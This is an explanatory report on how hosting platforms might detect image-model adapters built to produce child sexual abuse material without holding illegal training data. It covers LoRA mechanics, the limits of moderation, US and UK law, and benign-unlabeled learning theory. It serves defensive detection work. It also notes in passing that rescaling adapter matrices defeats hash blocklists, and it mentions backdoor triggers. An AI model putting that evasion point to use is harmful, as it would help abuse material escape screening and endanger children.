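# Detecting harmful fine-tuned model adapters without holding illegal training examples

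## Adapters, hosting platforms and how a detector's errors are measured

An adapter is a small file that changes what a large, openly available AI model produces. People make adapters for image generators to get a certain painting style, cartoon character or face, and they share large numbers of them on public websites. Some people make adapters to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in most countries includes AI-generated images. The websites that host adapters have strong reasons to find these files before anyone downloads them.

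The usual way to build a detector is to train a classifier on many examples of what it should catch and many examples of everything else. Platforms cannot do this, because the law generally forbids them to hold abuse images, train on them or generate new ones as a test. They do have many adapters that someone has checked and found benign, and far more that nobody has checked. The question is whether these two groups are enough to build a detector.

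### Base models, fine-tuning and the LoRA formula

A base model is a neural network that a company or research group has trained on a very large collection of captioned images and then released for anyone to download. Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL and the newer FLUX come up most often. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine its behaviour. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) worked with versions of these three models with 860 million to 12 billion weights, which take up roughly 1.7 to 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

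Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a small new set of images, so that the weights shift towards a new subject. Doing this to every weight takes expensive hardware and leaves the user with a second copy of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. The weights of a base model sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a given matrix W, LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

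W' = W + BA

The matrix B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W, so software can add it to W. The number r is the rank, and when it is small, B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 W contains a million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 contain 32,000 in total.

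Rank also limits what the correction can do. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. The adapted layer measures how strongly its input matches the pattern in A, then adds that much of B to its output. Rank 16 allows sixteen such pairs, which is very little compared with what W can express but still enough to teach a model somebody's face. The matrices for one adapter take up a few megabytes, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. File size grows in proportion to the rank, so some adapters are much larger.

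An adapter does nothing until somebody adds it to a base model, and the result depends on what that person then asks for, so "harmful" needs a careful definition. Suriyakumar and colleagues count an adapter as harmful only if its maker fine-tuned it directly on material from the prohibited category. This excludes harm that arises when a user combines several adapters or merges one into another model. The advantage of this definition is that it concerns the uploaded file itself, which is all a platform can see.

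### How a diffusion model makes an image

The base models are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the software starts from a grid of Gaussian noise, in which every value is drawn independently from a bell curve. The network estimates the noise in the grid, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, often for a few dozen steps, until a clean image remains. The user's prompt guides each step, in many models through cross-attention layers, which relate the words to the emerging image.

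Most of these models denoise a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels, and a separate decoder turns the result into a viewable image only after the last step. At each denoising step, the network's inner layers produce intermediate values, called activations, which a researcher can record. The researcher can therefore run an adapted model on noise, measure how it responds, and stop before decoding an image.

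### What platforms do now

Civitai and Hugging Face are two of the main places where people share adapters. Uploaders supply the file and a page with a title, tags and the name of the base model. Anyone can download the adapter and use it on a home computer, where the platform cannot see how it is used. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained on Civitai in one month.

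*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) observes that platforms of this kind generally prohibit models that can produce AI-generated CSAM, but that enforcement varies. Hugging Face's policies also ban non-consensual intimate imagery, yet *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) found evidence of output moderation in 3% of the Spaces it audited, which are small image-editing apps that users run on the site. Because the audit covered apps and not adapters, the figure is little evidence of how Hugging Face handles uploaded files, but it does show that a platform's written ban is weak evidence that the ban is enforced.

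Platforms moderate adapters mostly by checking description pages, tags, user reports and the images the model produces. A platform that suspects an adapter of producing CSAM can't check its images, because generating them may itself be a crime. Civitai scans images that users generate on its own servers, using in-house detectors that it says are 75% to 80% accurate, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025). Thorn is a child-safety nonprofit that builds detection technology and collects companies' accounts of their own safeguards. Civitai's scan doesn't cover images that people generate elsewhere with downloaded adapters.

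Civitai told Thorn that it had received 13,156 reports of models for violations related to child abuse or exploitation. To report a model, a user must fill in a longer form than for an image and supply evidence that the model generated the offending content. For a CSAM adapter, that evidence exists only after someone has made an illegal image. User reports can therefore lead to the removal of an adapter that is already causing harm, but they are poorly suited to blocking one at upload.

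After Civitai removes a model, it adds the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, to an internal list and automatically blocks later uploads of the same file. Invoke, a company that makes image-generation software, does something similar with Thorn's list of models verified as built to produce AI-generated CSAM. Hash lists almost never flag the wrong file. Civitai identifies models by SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value, and for practical purposes two different files never share a value.

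The same property makes the lists brittle. By design, changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of a SHA-256 hash, with no visible pattern. If someone doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, the product BA stays the same and the adapted model draws the same pictures, but the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Matching systems for photographs often avoid this problem by using perceptual hashes, which give similar values to pictures that look alike. No list of any kind can include an adapter that someone has only just finished training.

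A hash list also protects only the site that keeps it, unless sites share their lists. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The models reproduced the likenesses of celebrities and others, and the report does not concern CSAM. Uploaders gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and visitors to a separate website could look up which file was which. Screening titles and descriptions would not have caught any of these models, but a shared hash list could have caught every unaltered copy.

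### What the files disclose about themselves

Africa and colleagues measured how much a platform could learn by reading adapters' descriptions. They collected the description pages of 63,288 image adapters from one large hosting platform, along with the metadata inside the files. This metadata, which training software writes into the file's header, can record how the adapter was made.

The header usually records little about how an adapter was trained. One popular training program, which the study calls Software A, accounts for 21% of the adapters and writes a detailed header that covers the learning rate, the image dataset and how often each caption and trigger word appeared in training. A second program accounts for 45% and records only the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger word. The remaining third is a mixture. Two adapters that do the same thing can therefore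 have very different headers because their makers used different software.

The uploader also controls the whole header and can delete or falsify it, and the people with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. The survey's researchers searched the 13,224 detailed headers for signs of a backdoor, which makes an adapter misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret word. A rare trigger word appeared in 12.4% of them, which is unremarkable because hobbyists use such words to call up ordinary subjects. Only 22 adapters combined a rare trigger with regularization, a training technique that keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. That count includes only adapters whose headers still showed both signs, so it puts no useful upper limit on how many adapters have backdoors.

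The weights themselves are harder to falsify, because the adapter has to work. The survey's researchers used them to get a fairly complete picture of how people build adapters. Among adapters whose rank they could read, nearly half had rank 16, and about 88% had rank 32 or lower. FLUX was the base model for 68.7%, SDXL for 18.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4.0%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is nonetheless popular with researchers, since it is small and takes little compute to experiment on. Africa and colleagues built their main benchmark on it, and they had to train a separate detector for each base model.

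### How much harmful material there is

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK hotline that finds and assesses abuse imagery. In the first half of 2026, it counted 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of CSAM, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 with videos included. These are counts of what analysts came across, and they cannot be converted into a number of adapters because one adapter can produce any number of images.

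Direct figures on adapters are scarcer. Thorn (2025) describes a retrospective clean-up in which Civitai had removed 183 models optimised for producing AI-generated CSAM by January 2025. A few months earlier, Civitai had reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload such models and removing about five to ten a month. Civitai supplied these numbers, and Thorn did not verify them. At that time, Thorn still listed assessing new models before hosting them as something Civitai had yet to do.

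The base rate, the share of uploaded adapters that are harmful, is unknown and probably differs a good deal from one platform to another. Dividing five to ten removals a month by the hundreds of thousands of adapters trained in a month would suggest a few harmful files per 100,000. But the two figures come from different periods, many adapters never leave their maker's account, and the removals include only what somebody noticed.

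A hypothetical platform with 100,000 uploaded adapters, 10 of them harmful, can illustrate the arithmetic. That is close to the crude estimate, with some allowance for harmful files that nobody has found.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each adapter a score, and the platform flags the adapter for review if its score is above a threshold the platform has chosen. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful adapters but also more benign ones. Suppose a detector on the example platform, at some threshold, flags 9 of the 10 harmful adapters and 1,000 of the 99,990 benign ones.

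| Measure | Meaning | On the example platform |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of uploaded adapters that are harmful | 10 of 100,000, or 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of harmful adapters that the detector flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign adapters that the detector flags | 1,000 of 99,990, or 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged adapters that are harmful | 9 of 1,009, or 0.9% |
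| AUROC | Probability that a random harmful adapter scores above a random benign one | Depends on the scores, not on the threshold; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |

Recall is calculated only from harmful adapters and the false-positive rate only from benign ones, so neither changes if harmful uploads become rarer. Precision depends on both groups, so it falls. When harmful files are rare enough, a detector that is right about 99% of benign files can therefore still be wrong about more than 99% of the files it flags.

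In a similar case involving images, Amazon scanned billions of pieces of publicly available content it was considering as training data and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6% were false positives, but Amazon had already reported the whole batch to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material.

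Research papers on adapters tend to report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", first. It is convenient because it summarises the ranking without requiring a threshold and does not depend on the base rate, so researchers can estimate it on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign adapters. Both properties can mislead. An AUROC of 0.99 means that a harmful adapter outscores a benign one in 99% of random pairings. On the example platform, the average harmful adapter would still have about 1,000 benign adapters ranked above it. Two detectors with that same AUROC can also differ greatly in practice. One might rank nine of the ten harmful adapters at the very top of the list and the tenth far down, while the other ranks all ten around thousandth place. A platform with time to review a hundred files would find nine harmful adapters with the first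 detector and none with the second.

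## What the law lets a platform hold, train on and generate

The developer of a detector for harmful adapters could use three kinds of material: abuse images, adapters trained on them, and the pictures those adapters generate. The developer could train adapters on the images and use them as positive examples, meaning adapters labelled as harmful. Adapters that offenders made would be better positive examples, because they are what the detector has to catch. Generating pictures is the obvious way to confirm that a suspect adapter is harmful.

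A platform can rarely hold abuse images lawfully, whether they were photographed or generated by a model. The law on adapter files is newer and less settled, and it differs between the US and the UK.

### Abuse images and generated pictures in the United States

Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what under US law:

| | Access abuse images | Use hashes of known images | Train on abuse images | Generate abuse images |
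|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and platforms | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Federal statutes support the table's row for platforms. Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute child pornography, the statute's term for CSAM. The definition includes computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from pictures of a real child. A person has a defence if they have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defence does not allow anyone to keep the images as a training set, and the section has no exception for research or safety testing.

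The narrow exceptions arise mainly from the duty to report. Under section 2258A, a platform that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it does not have to search for such material. It must also preserve what it reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year and lets a platform keep the material longer to prevent the online exploitation of children. A platform can therefore lawfully hold some abuse images that it did not seek out. Kale and colleagues add that, in certain cases, it may also be allowed to extract embeddings (numerical summaries of each image) from them and train a detector on those embeddings.

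This helps with detecting images but does little for detecting adapters. To turn preserved images into positive examples of harmful adapters, the platform would have to fine-tune a model on them, which would create the kind of file it is trying to keep out.

Hotlines may hold abuse images, train on them, and give other institutions limited, secure access. But they cannot legally generate new images, so a US hotline that receives a suspect adapter cannot run it to see what it generates. The police can, although Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical staff. The researchers want policymakers to create a secure route for vetted institutions to test whether models can generate abuse images.

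The US case *United States v. Anderegg* has raised the question of whether privately possessing AI-generated obscene images of minors is a crime. Prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion to make such images. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the production and distribution charges stand, and the government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

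The *Stanley* right to keep material at home is of little use to a platform, which stores files on commercial servers and distributes them to strangers. The Supreme Court has declined to extend that right to distribution, or to the possession of abuse images of real children. British law has no equivalent protection. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two systems for forensic investigators.

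### When an unfinished image counts as an image

A platform that stops a model before it finishes an image may still break the ban on generating images, depending on how far the model has got. US federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 similarly covers data that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph, an image that looks like a photograph but was made some other way.

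A fully denoised image that only needs decoding seems to fit both definitions. Activations recorded at the first denoising step, when the grid is still almost pure noise, fit them much less clearly. This is an inference from the wording, and neither definition was written with diffusion models in mind. A platform planning to probe suspect adapters this way would be wise to get legal advice on exactly which denoising step to stop at.

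Under the same wording, an adapter might itself count as stored data that software can convert into an image. The British government evidently thought it did not. In its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office said that AI-generated CSAM was already illegal to make, possess and distribute, but that the fine-tuned models were not. Parliament created a separate offence to close that gap.

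### Adapter files and the new British offence

The US summary does not cover adapters. Kale and colleagues recommend legislation that would make people liable for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce AI-generated CSAM, which suggests that existing federal law covers such adapters only indirectly. For example, an adapter trained on abuse images is evidence that its maker possessed them, and a platform that knew this might well have to report it. Collecting harmful adapters for research is still risky, since even compiling a list of their hashes can involve visiting dark-web sites dedicated to child abuse.

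Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. It is now an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so an adapter plainly qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company officers who consent to the offence or connive at it are also guilty, and the offence applies to UK nationals and UK companies abroad.

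Whether something is a CSA image-generator depends on what it was made or adapted for. A general-purpose image model doesn't become one merely because a determined user could get an illegal picture out of it. In the Home Office factsheet, the government says it is targeting offenders who optimise models to generate CSA images and that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

This legal category is broader than Suriyakumar and colleagues' definition of a harmful adapter, which requires direct fine-tuning on prohibited material. Under the Act, an adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a particular child also counts if its maker intended it for producing abuse images. Such files exist. The Home Office cites an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, with links to optimised models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. The weights of an adapter trained on innocent photographs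 of a face may look much like those of any other face adapter, so a detector that looks for traces of prohibited training material could miss it even when working perfectly.

The kinds of image the offence covers also vary within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it covers photographs, pseudo-photographs and "prohibited images", which include drawings and cartoons. The Act's Scottish version leaves out prohibited images, so an adapter that produces only cartoons may be a CSA image-generator in the rest of the UK but not in Scotland.

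Several defences and exemptions matter to a platform or a detector builder:

- A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it.
- Someone who received a generator unasked has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- Anyone charged with the offence, including with making a generator, has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and the intelligence agencies have defences of their own.
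- A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know, when the user provided the file, that it was a generator, and if it promptly removed the file or disabled access to it on finding out.

The defence for detecting crime does not require a licence, but a detector builder would have to prove it after being charged, which makes it a poor basis for a research programme. It also applies only to the new offence. A platform that ran a suspect adapter and produced an abuse image would face a separate charge under the 1978 Act, where the corresponding defence requires proof that making the image was necessary.

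In late August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. Under section 255 of the Act, the Secretary of State sets the start date by regulations. Section 99, which covers images of adults, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It makes it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. Unlike section 72, it does not prohibit possession. As far as section 99 goes, a British researcher could collect "nudifying" adapters of adults as positive examples, provided that nobody generated images of real people with them or passed the files on.

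The European Union has been slower. In 2024 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's directive on child sexual abuse to expressly cover AI-generated material. In 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

### Whether a detector's flag gives a host cause to suspect

Running a detector can weaken a platform's legal position. If a flag gives the platform cause to suspect an adapter, the platform loses one of its defences for possessing and supplying that file, which it would have kept if it had never scanned the file. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not mention automated flags, so what follows is inference.

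On the example platform, 9 of the 1,009 flagged adapters were harmful. A flagged file is about ninety times as likely to be harmful as a random upload, but it is still almost certainly benign. Whether this gives cause for suspicion depends on the legal threshold, which English courts have set low in other settings. In *R v Da Silva*, a 2006 money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that to suspect something is to think there is a possibility, more than fanciful, that it is true. A prosecutor could argue that a chance of one in 112 is more than fanciful. The defence could reply that a reasonable person learns very little about any one file from an alarm that is wrong 111 times out of 112.

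Neither side has an obviously better argument at that level of precision. The prosecutor's case becomes much stronger at higher precision. If a stricter threshold flagged twelve files and six were harmful, the platform would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect any particular file.

The exemption for hosts depends instead on what the host knows, and a flag with a precision of 0.9%, or even 50%, is not knowledge. A platform that screens its uploads should therefore keep the exemption for files that users have given it to store, even if it loses the other defence. This removes most of the incentive not to screen. The exemption does not protect a platform that ignores its own detector indefinitely, since English courts can treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as a form of knowledge.

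What a platform should do with a flagged file is less clear. A trained reviewer can look at a photograph and decide, but a platform cannot check an adapter this way, so it may never know whether its suspicion is correct. Disabling access to everything the detector flags would satisfy the exemption, but on the example platform it would block 1,000 benign adapters to stop 9 harmful ones.

The exemption covers *storing* what a user provided, which arguably does not include copying flagged adapters into a separate research collection to improve the detector. The platform would then have to rely on the defence for detecting crime. That defence fits the purpose well enough, but the platform would bear the burden of proof.

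In November 2026 Ofcom, the UK regulator, finalised rules that will require large platforms to look for CSAM in publicly shared content, including previously unseen images. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). They also require platforms of any size that host users' content to permanently ban adults found to be sharing CSAM, with some exceptions. The detection rule seems to cover the sample pictures on an adapter's page, but it is doubtful that it covers the adapter file, because the file is not itself an image.

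### The technology testing defence

The British government addresses the problem of checking models with a separate defence for authorised testers. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State can make regulations to protect people they have authorised to test technology. Testing can mean investigating whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether the tool can create it. The first is almost exactly what a platform needs to find out about a suspect adapter.

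The offences the defence can cover include making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as the new offence concerning generators. An authorised tester could therefore hold a harmful adapter, run it and look at the result. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime.

The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. The Act itself names no testers. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it had technology companies and child safety charities in mind as testers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gave the IWF as an example of an organisation that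 ministers could approve.

The announcement was about checking models before their developers release them. Section 111 is broader, and nothing in it excludes adapters that strangers have uploaded to a platform. It is less certain whether an authorised tester could use harmful adapters to *train* a detector. The section protects activities "in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology". Measuring how many harmful adapters a detector catches is close to that description, particularly if the tester has to run the adapters anyway to confirm what they do. Training a new detector for a platform to use fits the description less well. The regulations could settle whether it is covered.

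### The data a detector builder can lawfully use

These rules leave a detector builder in one of three situations. In the most restricted, the builder has only benign adapters, such as ones the builder trained on licensed pictures or uploads whose makers have shown what they trained them on. Nobody has cause to suspect these files, so a university group with no special legal status can work with them freely. The detector has to learn what benign adapters look like and flag any that differ.

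A platform also has unlabeled adapters, which nobody has established as harmful or benign. On the example platform, about ten of them would be harmful. The platform already stores these files under the exemption for hosts, and it can compare them with the benign set to look for anything that the benign set lacks.

An outside research team that downloaded the whole collection would have a weaker case under section 72, because it would not be storing files for users. It would have to argue that knowing one upload in 10,000 is harmful gives it no cause to suspect any particular upload. That argument seems sound, but it is weaker for any file the team's own detector flags.

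In the remaining situation, labelled positive examples exist but only an authorised body can handle them. This could be a police force, a designated tester in the UK or, for tasks without image generation, a hotline. The platform develops its detector on benign and unlabelled adapters and sends the software to the authorised body, which runs it on the harmful adapters it holds and reports how many the detector caught at each threshold. The platform learns the detector's recall without receiving a harmful file. At least one research team has tested a detector on adapters held by authorised bodies.

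The authorised body might also train the detector on its own collection and return the trained classifier. A classifier that only outputs a score cannot generate images, so it should not count as a CSA image-generator. If ministers authorised a platform's own staff as testers, the platform could hold positive examples itself, subject to any conditions of the authorisation.

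## Theory: learning from benign and unlabeled adapters

In theory, with unlimited data, comparing uploads with a benign set would rank adapters as well as a detector trained on real harmful examples. But the comparison needs a lot of data when only 10 uploads in 100,000 are harmful.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Most of the theory was developed for the reverse problem, in which the labelled examples belong to the class that the detector should find. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on labelled positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) give the example of a specialised database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't do this. The aim is to search a general protein database for signal-carrying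 proteins that the specialists have missed.

Elkan and Noto train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabeled ones, as if every unlabeled example were negative. Write s = 1 if an example has a label and y = 1 if it is positive. The classifier estimates P(s = 1 | x), the probability that an example with features x has a label, when the user wants P(y = 1 | x). Suppose that every positive has the same chance c of having a label, whatever its features. Then

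P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x)

The probability that an example is labeled is a constant multiple of the probability that it belongs to the labeled class, so a classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled examples still ranks them in the right order. This relies on an assumption that Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random".

Later methods work with a classifier's risk, which is its average loss, or penalty for wrong answers. Ordinary training needs the average loss on negatives, but here no negatives are labelled. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, and Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, estimate the negatives' share of the loss by subtraction. The unlabeled mixture consists of positives and negatives, so they subtract the positives' share from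 the average loss on the mixture. Kiryo and colleagues trained a neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. It ended with a lower test error than a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

All these methods start from labelled positives. A platform that is not allowed to hold harmful adapters has none, so it has to swap the two classes and treat benign adapters as the positives.

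### Swapping the labelled class

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, worked out the theory for this mirror problem, benign-unlabeled learning. Describe each adapter by a list of numbers x, computed from its weights or its behaviour. Let p₀(x) be the density of benign adapters at x, which measures how common those features are among them, and let p₁(x) be the density of harmful ones. If q is the base rate, the uploads have the density

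pᵤ(x) = (1 − q) p₀(x) + q p₁(x)

The ideal detector would rank adapters by p₁/p₀. By a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking catches more harmful adapters at a given false-positive rate. The platform can't compute that ratio without harmful examples, but it can divide the equation above by p₀:

pᵤ(x) / p₀(x) = (1 − q) + q · p₁(x) / p₀(x)

As long as q is above zero, the left side rises whenever p₁/p₀ rises, so both ratios rank adapters in the same order. The platform can estimate pᵤ/p₀ without knowing q by training an ordinary classifier to tell its benign examples from its uploads. To set a threshold, it measures what share of held-out benign adapters score above each candidate threshold.

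Modelling the benign adapters alone only shows whether an upload is unusual, so it can miss a harmful adapter whose features are common among benign ones. Blanchard and colleagues point out that many such adapters together make the uploads denser in that region than the benign examples predict, and that comparing the two sets can detect this difference.

When harmful adapters are rare among uploads, even a perfect classifier may score a suspicious adapter only slightly above an ordinary one. If some features are 1,000 times as common among harmful adapters as among benign ones, then on the example platform, where q is 0.0001, the ratio pᵤ/p₀ is 1.1 for an adapter with those features and about 1 for an ordinary adapter. With 10,000 benign examples and 100,000 uploads, a perfect classifier would give the suspicious adapter a 91.7% probability of coming from the uploads and the ordinary one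 90.9%. That ranking is correct, but a real classifier would have to learn this very small difference from its training data.

### The risk formula and the unknown base rate

The subtraction trick also works in the mirror problem. Let g be the classifier, with 1 standing for harmful and 0 for benign, and let E₁, E₀ and Eᵤ be averages over harmful adapters, benign adapters and uploads. The risk is

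R = q E₁[loss(g, 1)] + (1 − q) E₀[loss(g, 0)]

The platform has no data for the first term. But the average over uploads splits into a harmful and a benign part:

Eᵤ[loss(g, 1)] = q E₁[loss(g, 1)] + (1 − q) E₀[loss(g, 1)]

Solving this for the harmful part and substituting it into the risk gives

R = Eᵤ[loss(g, 1)] + (1 − q) E₀[loss(g, 0) − loss(g, 1)]

The platform can estimate both averages from files it has. In effect, it treats every upload as harmful and then corrects for the benign ones.

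The correction introduces the noise. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the penalty for missed harmful adapters, q E₁[loss(g, 1)], is at most 0.0001, even if the classifier misses all of them. The platform must estimate this penalty as the difference between two much larger quantities. For a rule that flags 1% of benign adapters, the sampling error from 10,000 benign examples is about 0.001, ten times the largest possible penalty.

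The estimate will therefore often be negative, even though the true penalty cannot be. Kiryo and colleagues found that flexible neural networks overfit badly in the equivalent situation, with the estimated training risk falling below zero while the test error got worse. To remedy this, they replaced negative estimates with zero. On the example platform, that would often leave no penalty for missing harmful adapters.

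The formula also needs a value for q. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that a rough guess is enough when the labelled class makes up most of the unlabeled data, as benign adapters do. By their formula, a platform that guessed 0.1% instead of the true 0.01% would train its classifier as if the base rate were 0.01002%. But their result concerns the share of all uploads that a classifier gets wrong, and a detector that never flags anything gets only 0.01% of them wrong. It makes more sense to fix a false-positive rate and seek the highest recall, as Blanchard and colleagues do.

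The platform would still like to know q, if only to know how many harmful adapters it hosts, but the data cannot determine q without a further assumption. Suppose the platform knew p₀ and pᵤ exactly, and they differed by 10 uploads in 100,000. That difference could come from 10 harmful adapters, all unlike benign ones, or from 1,000 harmful adapters, 990 of which had the same mix of features as benign ones. The total density of uploads would be the same in both cases.

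Blanchard and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that no part of the harmful density looks like the benign one. Then q is the smallest value that fits, which is 1 minus the lowest value of pᵤ/p₀. The assumption is doubtful for adapters, because harmful adapters trained on innocent photographs of a particular child may be indistinguishable from other face adapters. If so, the calculation gives only a lower limit on q. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, even under the assumption, no method can give a useful upper limit on q that is valid for all distributions. From these data alone, a platform could therefore find statistical evidence that it hosts harmful adapters, but not that it hosts few.

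Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove a limit on what a method can guarantee when the base rate is unknown. If no available classifier is perfect, the best guarantee without further assumptions is an error rate within a certain factor of the best classifier's. That factor is the share of the larger class divided by the share of the smaller, which is 9,999 on the example platform. If the best classifier got one upload in 100,000 wrong, the guarantee would allow an error rate of about 10%, a thousand times worse than flagging nothing. This is a worst case, and the error may be lower on real data, but a platform can't conclude that from the theory.

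### Ten harmful adapters among 100,000 uploads

Suppose the example platform has 10,000 labelled benign adapters, chosen at random from all benign uploads, and wants to test a rule. The rule flags 1% of benign adapters and 90% of harmful ones, but the platform does not know these rates. It sees only how many files the rule flags in each set.

The rule flags about 100 of the benign examples. If the uploads were all benign too, it would flag ten times as many, or about 1,000. The ten harmful uploads raise the expected number to 1,009, and this excess of 9 flags is the only evidence that the rule works.

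Chance variation makes a rule that catches nine of the ten harmful adapters indistinguishable from one that catches none. The number of flagged benign examples will typically differ from the expected 100 by about 10, which becomes an error of about 100 when the platform scales the count up to 100,000 uploads. The number of flagged uploads also varies by about 31. These errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a total error of about 104, compared with the nine extra flags from the better rule.

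A rule with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.01% does much better. It flags about one benign example and 19 uploads, 9 of them harmful. The excess is still 9, but the sampling error is now about 10.

| False-positive rate | Labelled benign adapters | Excess flags | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 104 |
| 1% | Unlimited | 9 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 9 | 4.5 |
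| 0.01% | Unlimited | 9 | 3.2 |

Collecting more benign examples makes the effect detectable under the strict rule but not under the looser 1% rule, because the variation among the uploads remains. More uploads would help, since the excess grows in proportion to their number and the sampling error grows only with its square root. With equal numbers of benign examples and uploads, the excess reaches three times the sampling error at about 220,000 of each for the strict rule and about 22 million for the 1% rule. Blanchard and colleagues say that their method suits rare anomalies if the unlabeled sample is large enough, and these figures give an idea of how large.

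Training a classifier is even harder, because it means choosing among a huge number of rules instead of testing one. With 1,000 unrelated rules that each flag 1% of benign adapters and no harmful ones, the best rule would show an excess of more than 300 flags by luck alone, and training would select it over the rule that works.

The platform also could not easily find out that this had happened. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows that performance measured against unlabeled data is biased, and that correcting it requires the class proportions. The bias is extreme in the mirror problem. A perfect detector, tested on how well it separates uploads from benign examples, would have an AUROC of 0.50005, compared with 0.5 for a useless one. The sampling error on the example platform would be about 0.003, which is sixty times the difference.

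Blanchard and colleagues found the decline at much higher base rates. They tested 18 standard datasets and varied the share of anomalies in the unlabeled data. On the "heart" dataset, comparing the labeled and unlabeled sets gave an AUROC of 0.854 when half the unlabeled records were anomalies and 0.593 when a tenth were. Modeling the normal records alone gave 0.793 in both cases. The heart dataset is small, with about 95 labeled normal records. On an easier dataset about mushrooms, the comparison still reached 0.995 when a tenth of the unlabeled records were anomalies, but that share is a thousand times the base rate on the example platform.

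Blanchard and colleagues also tried a hybrid that adds artificial points, spread evenly over the range of the data, to the unlabeled set. If the set has too few real anomalies to learn from, the classifier learns to separate normal records from the artificial points instead, and so flags whatever is unusual. On the heart dataset, this raised the AUROC to as much as 0.778 when anomalies made up a tenth of the unlabeled set. With 10 harmful uploads in 100,000, the classifier would rely almost entirely on the artificial points.

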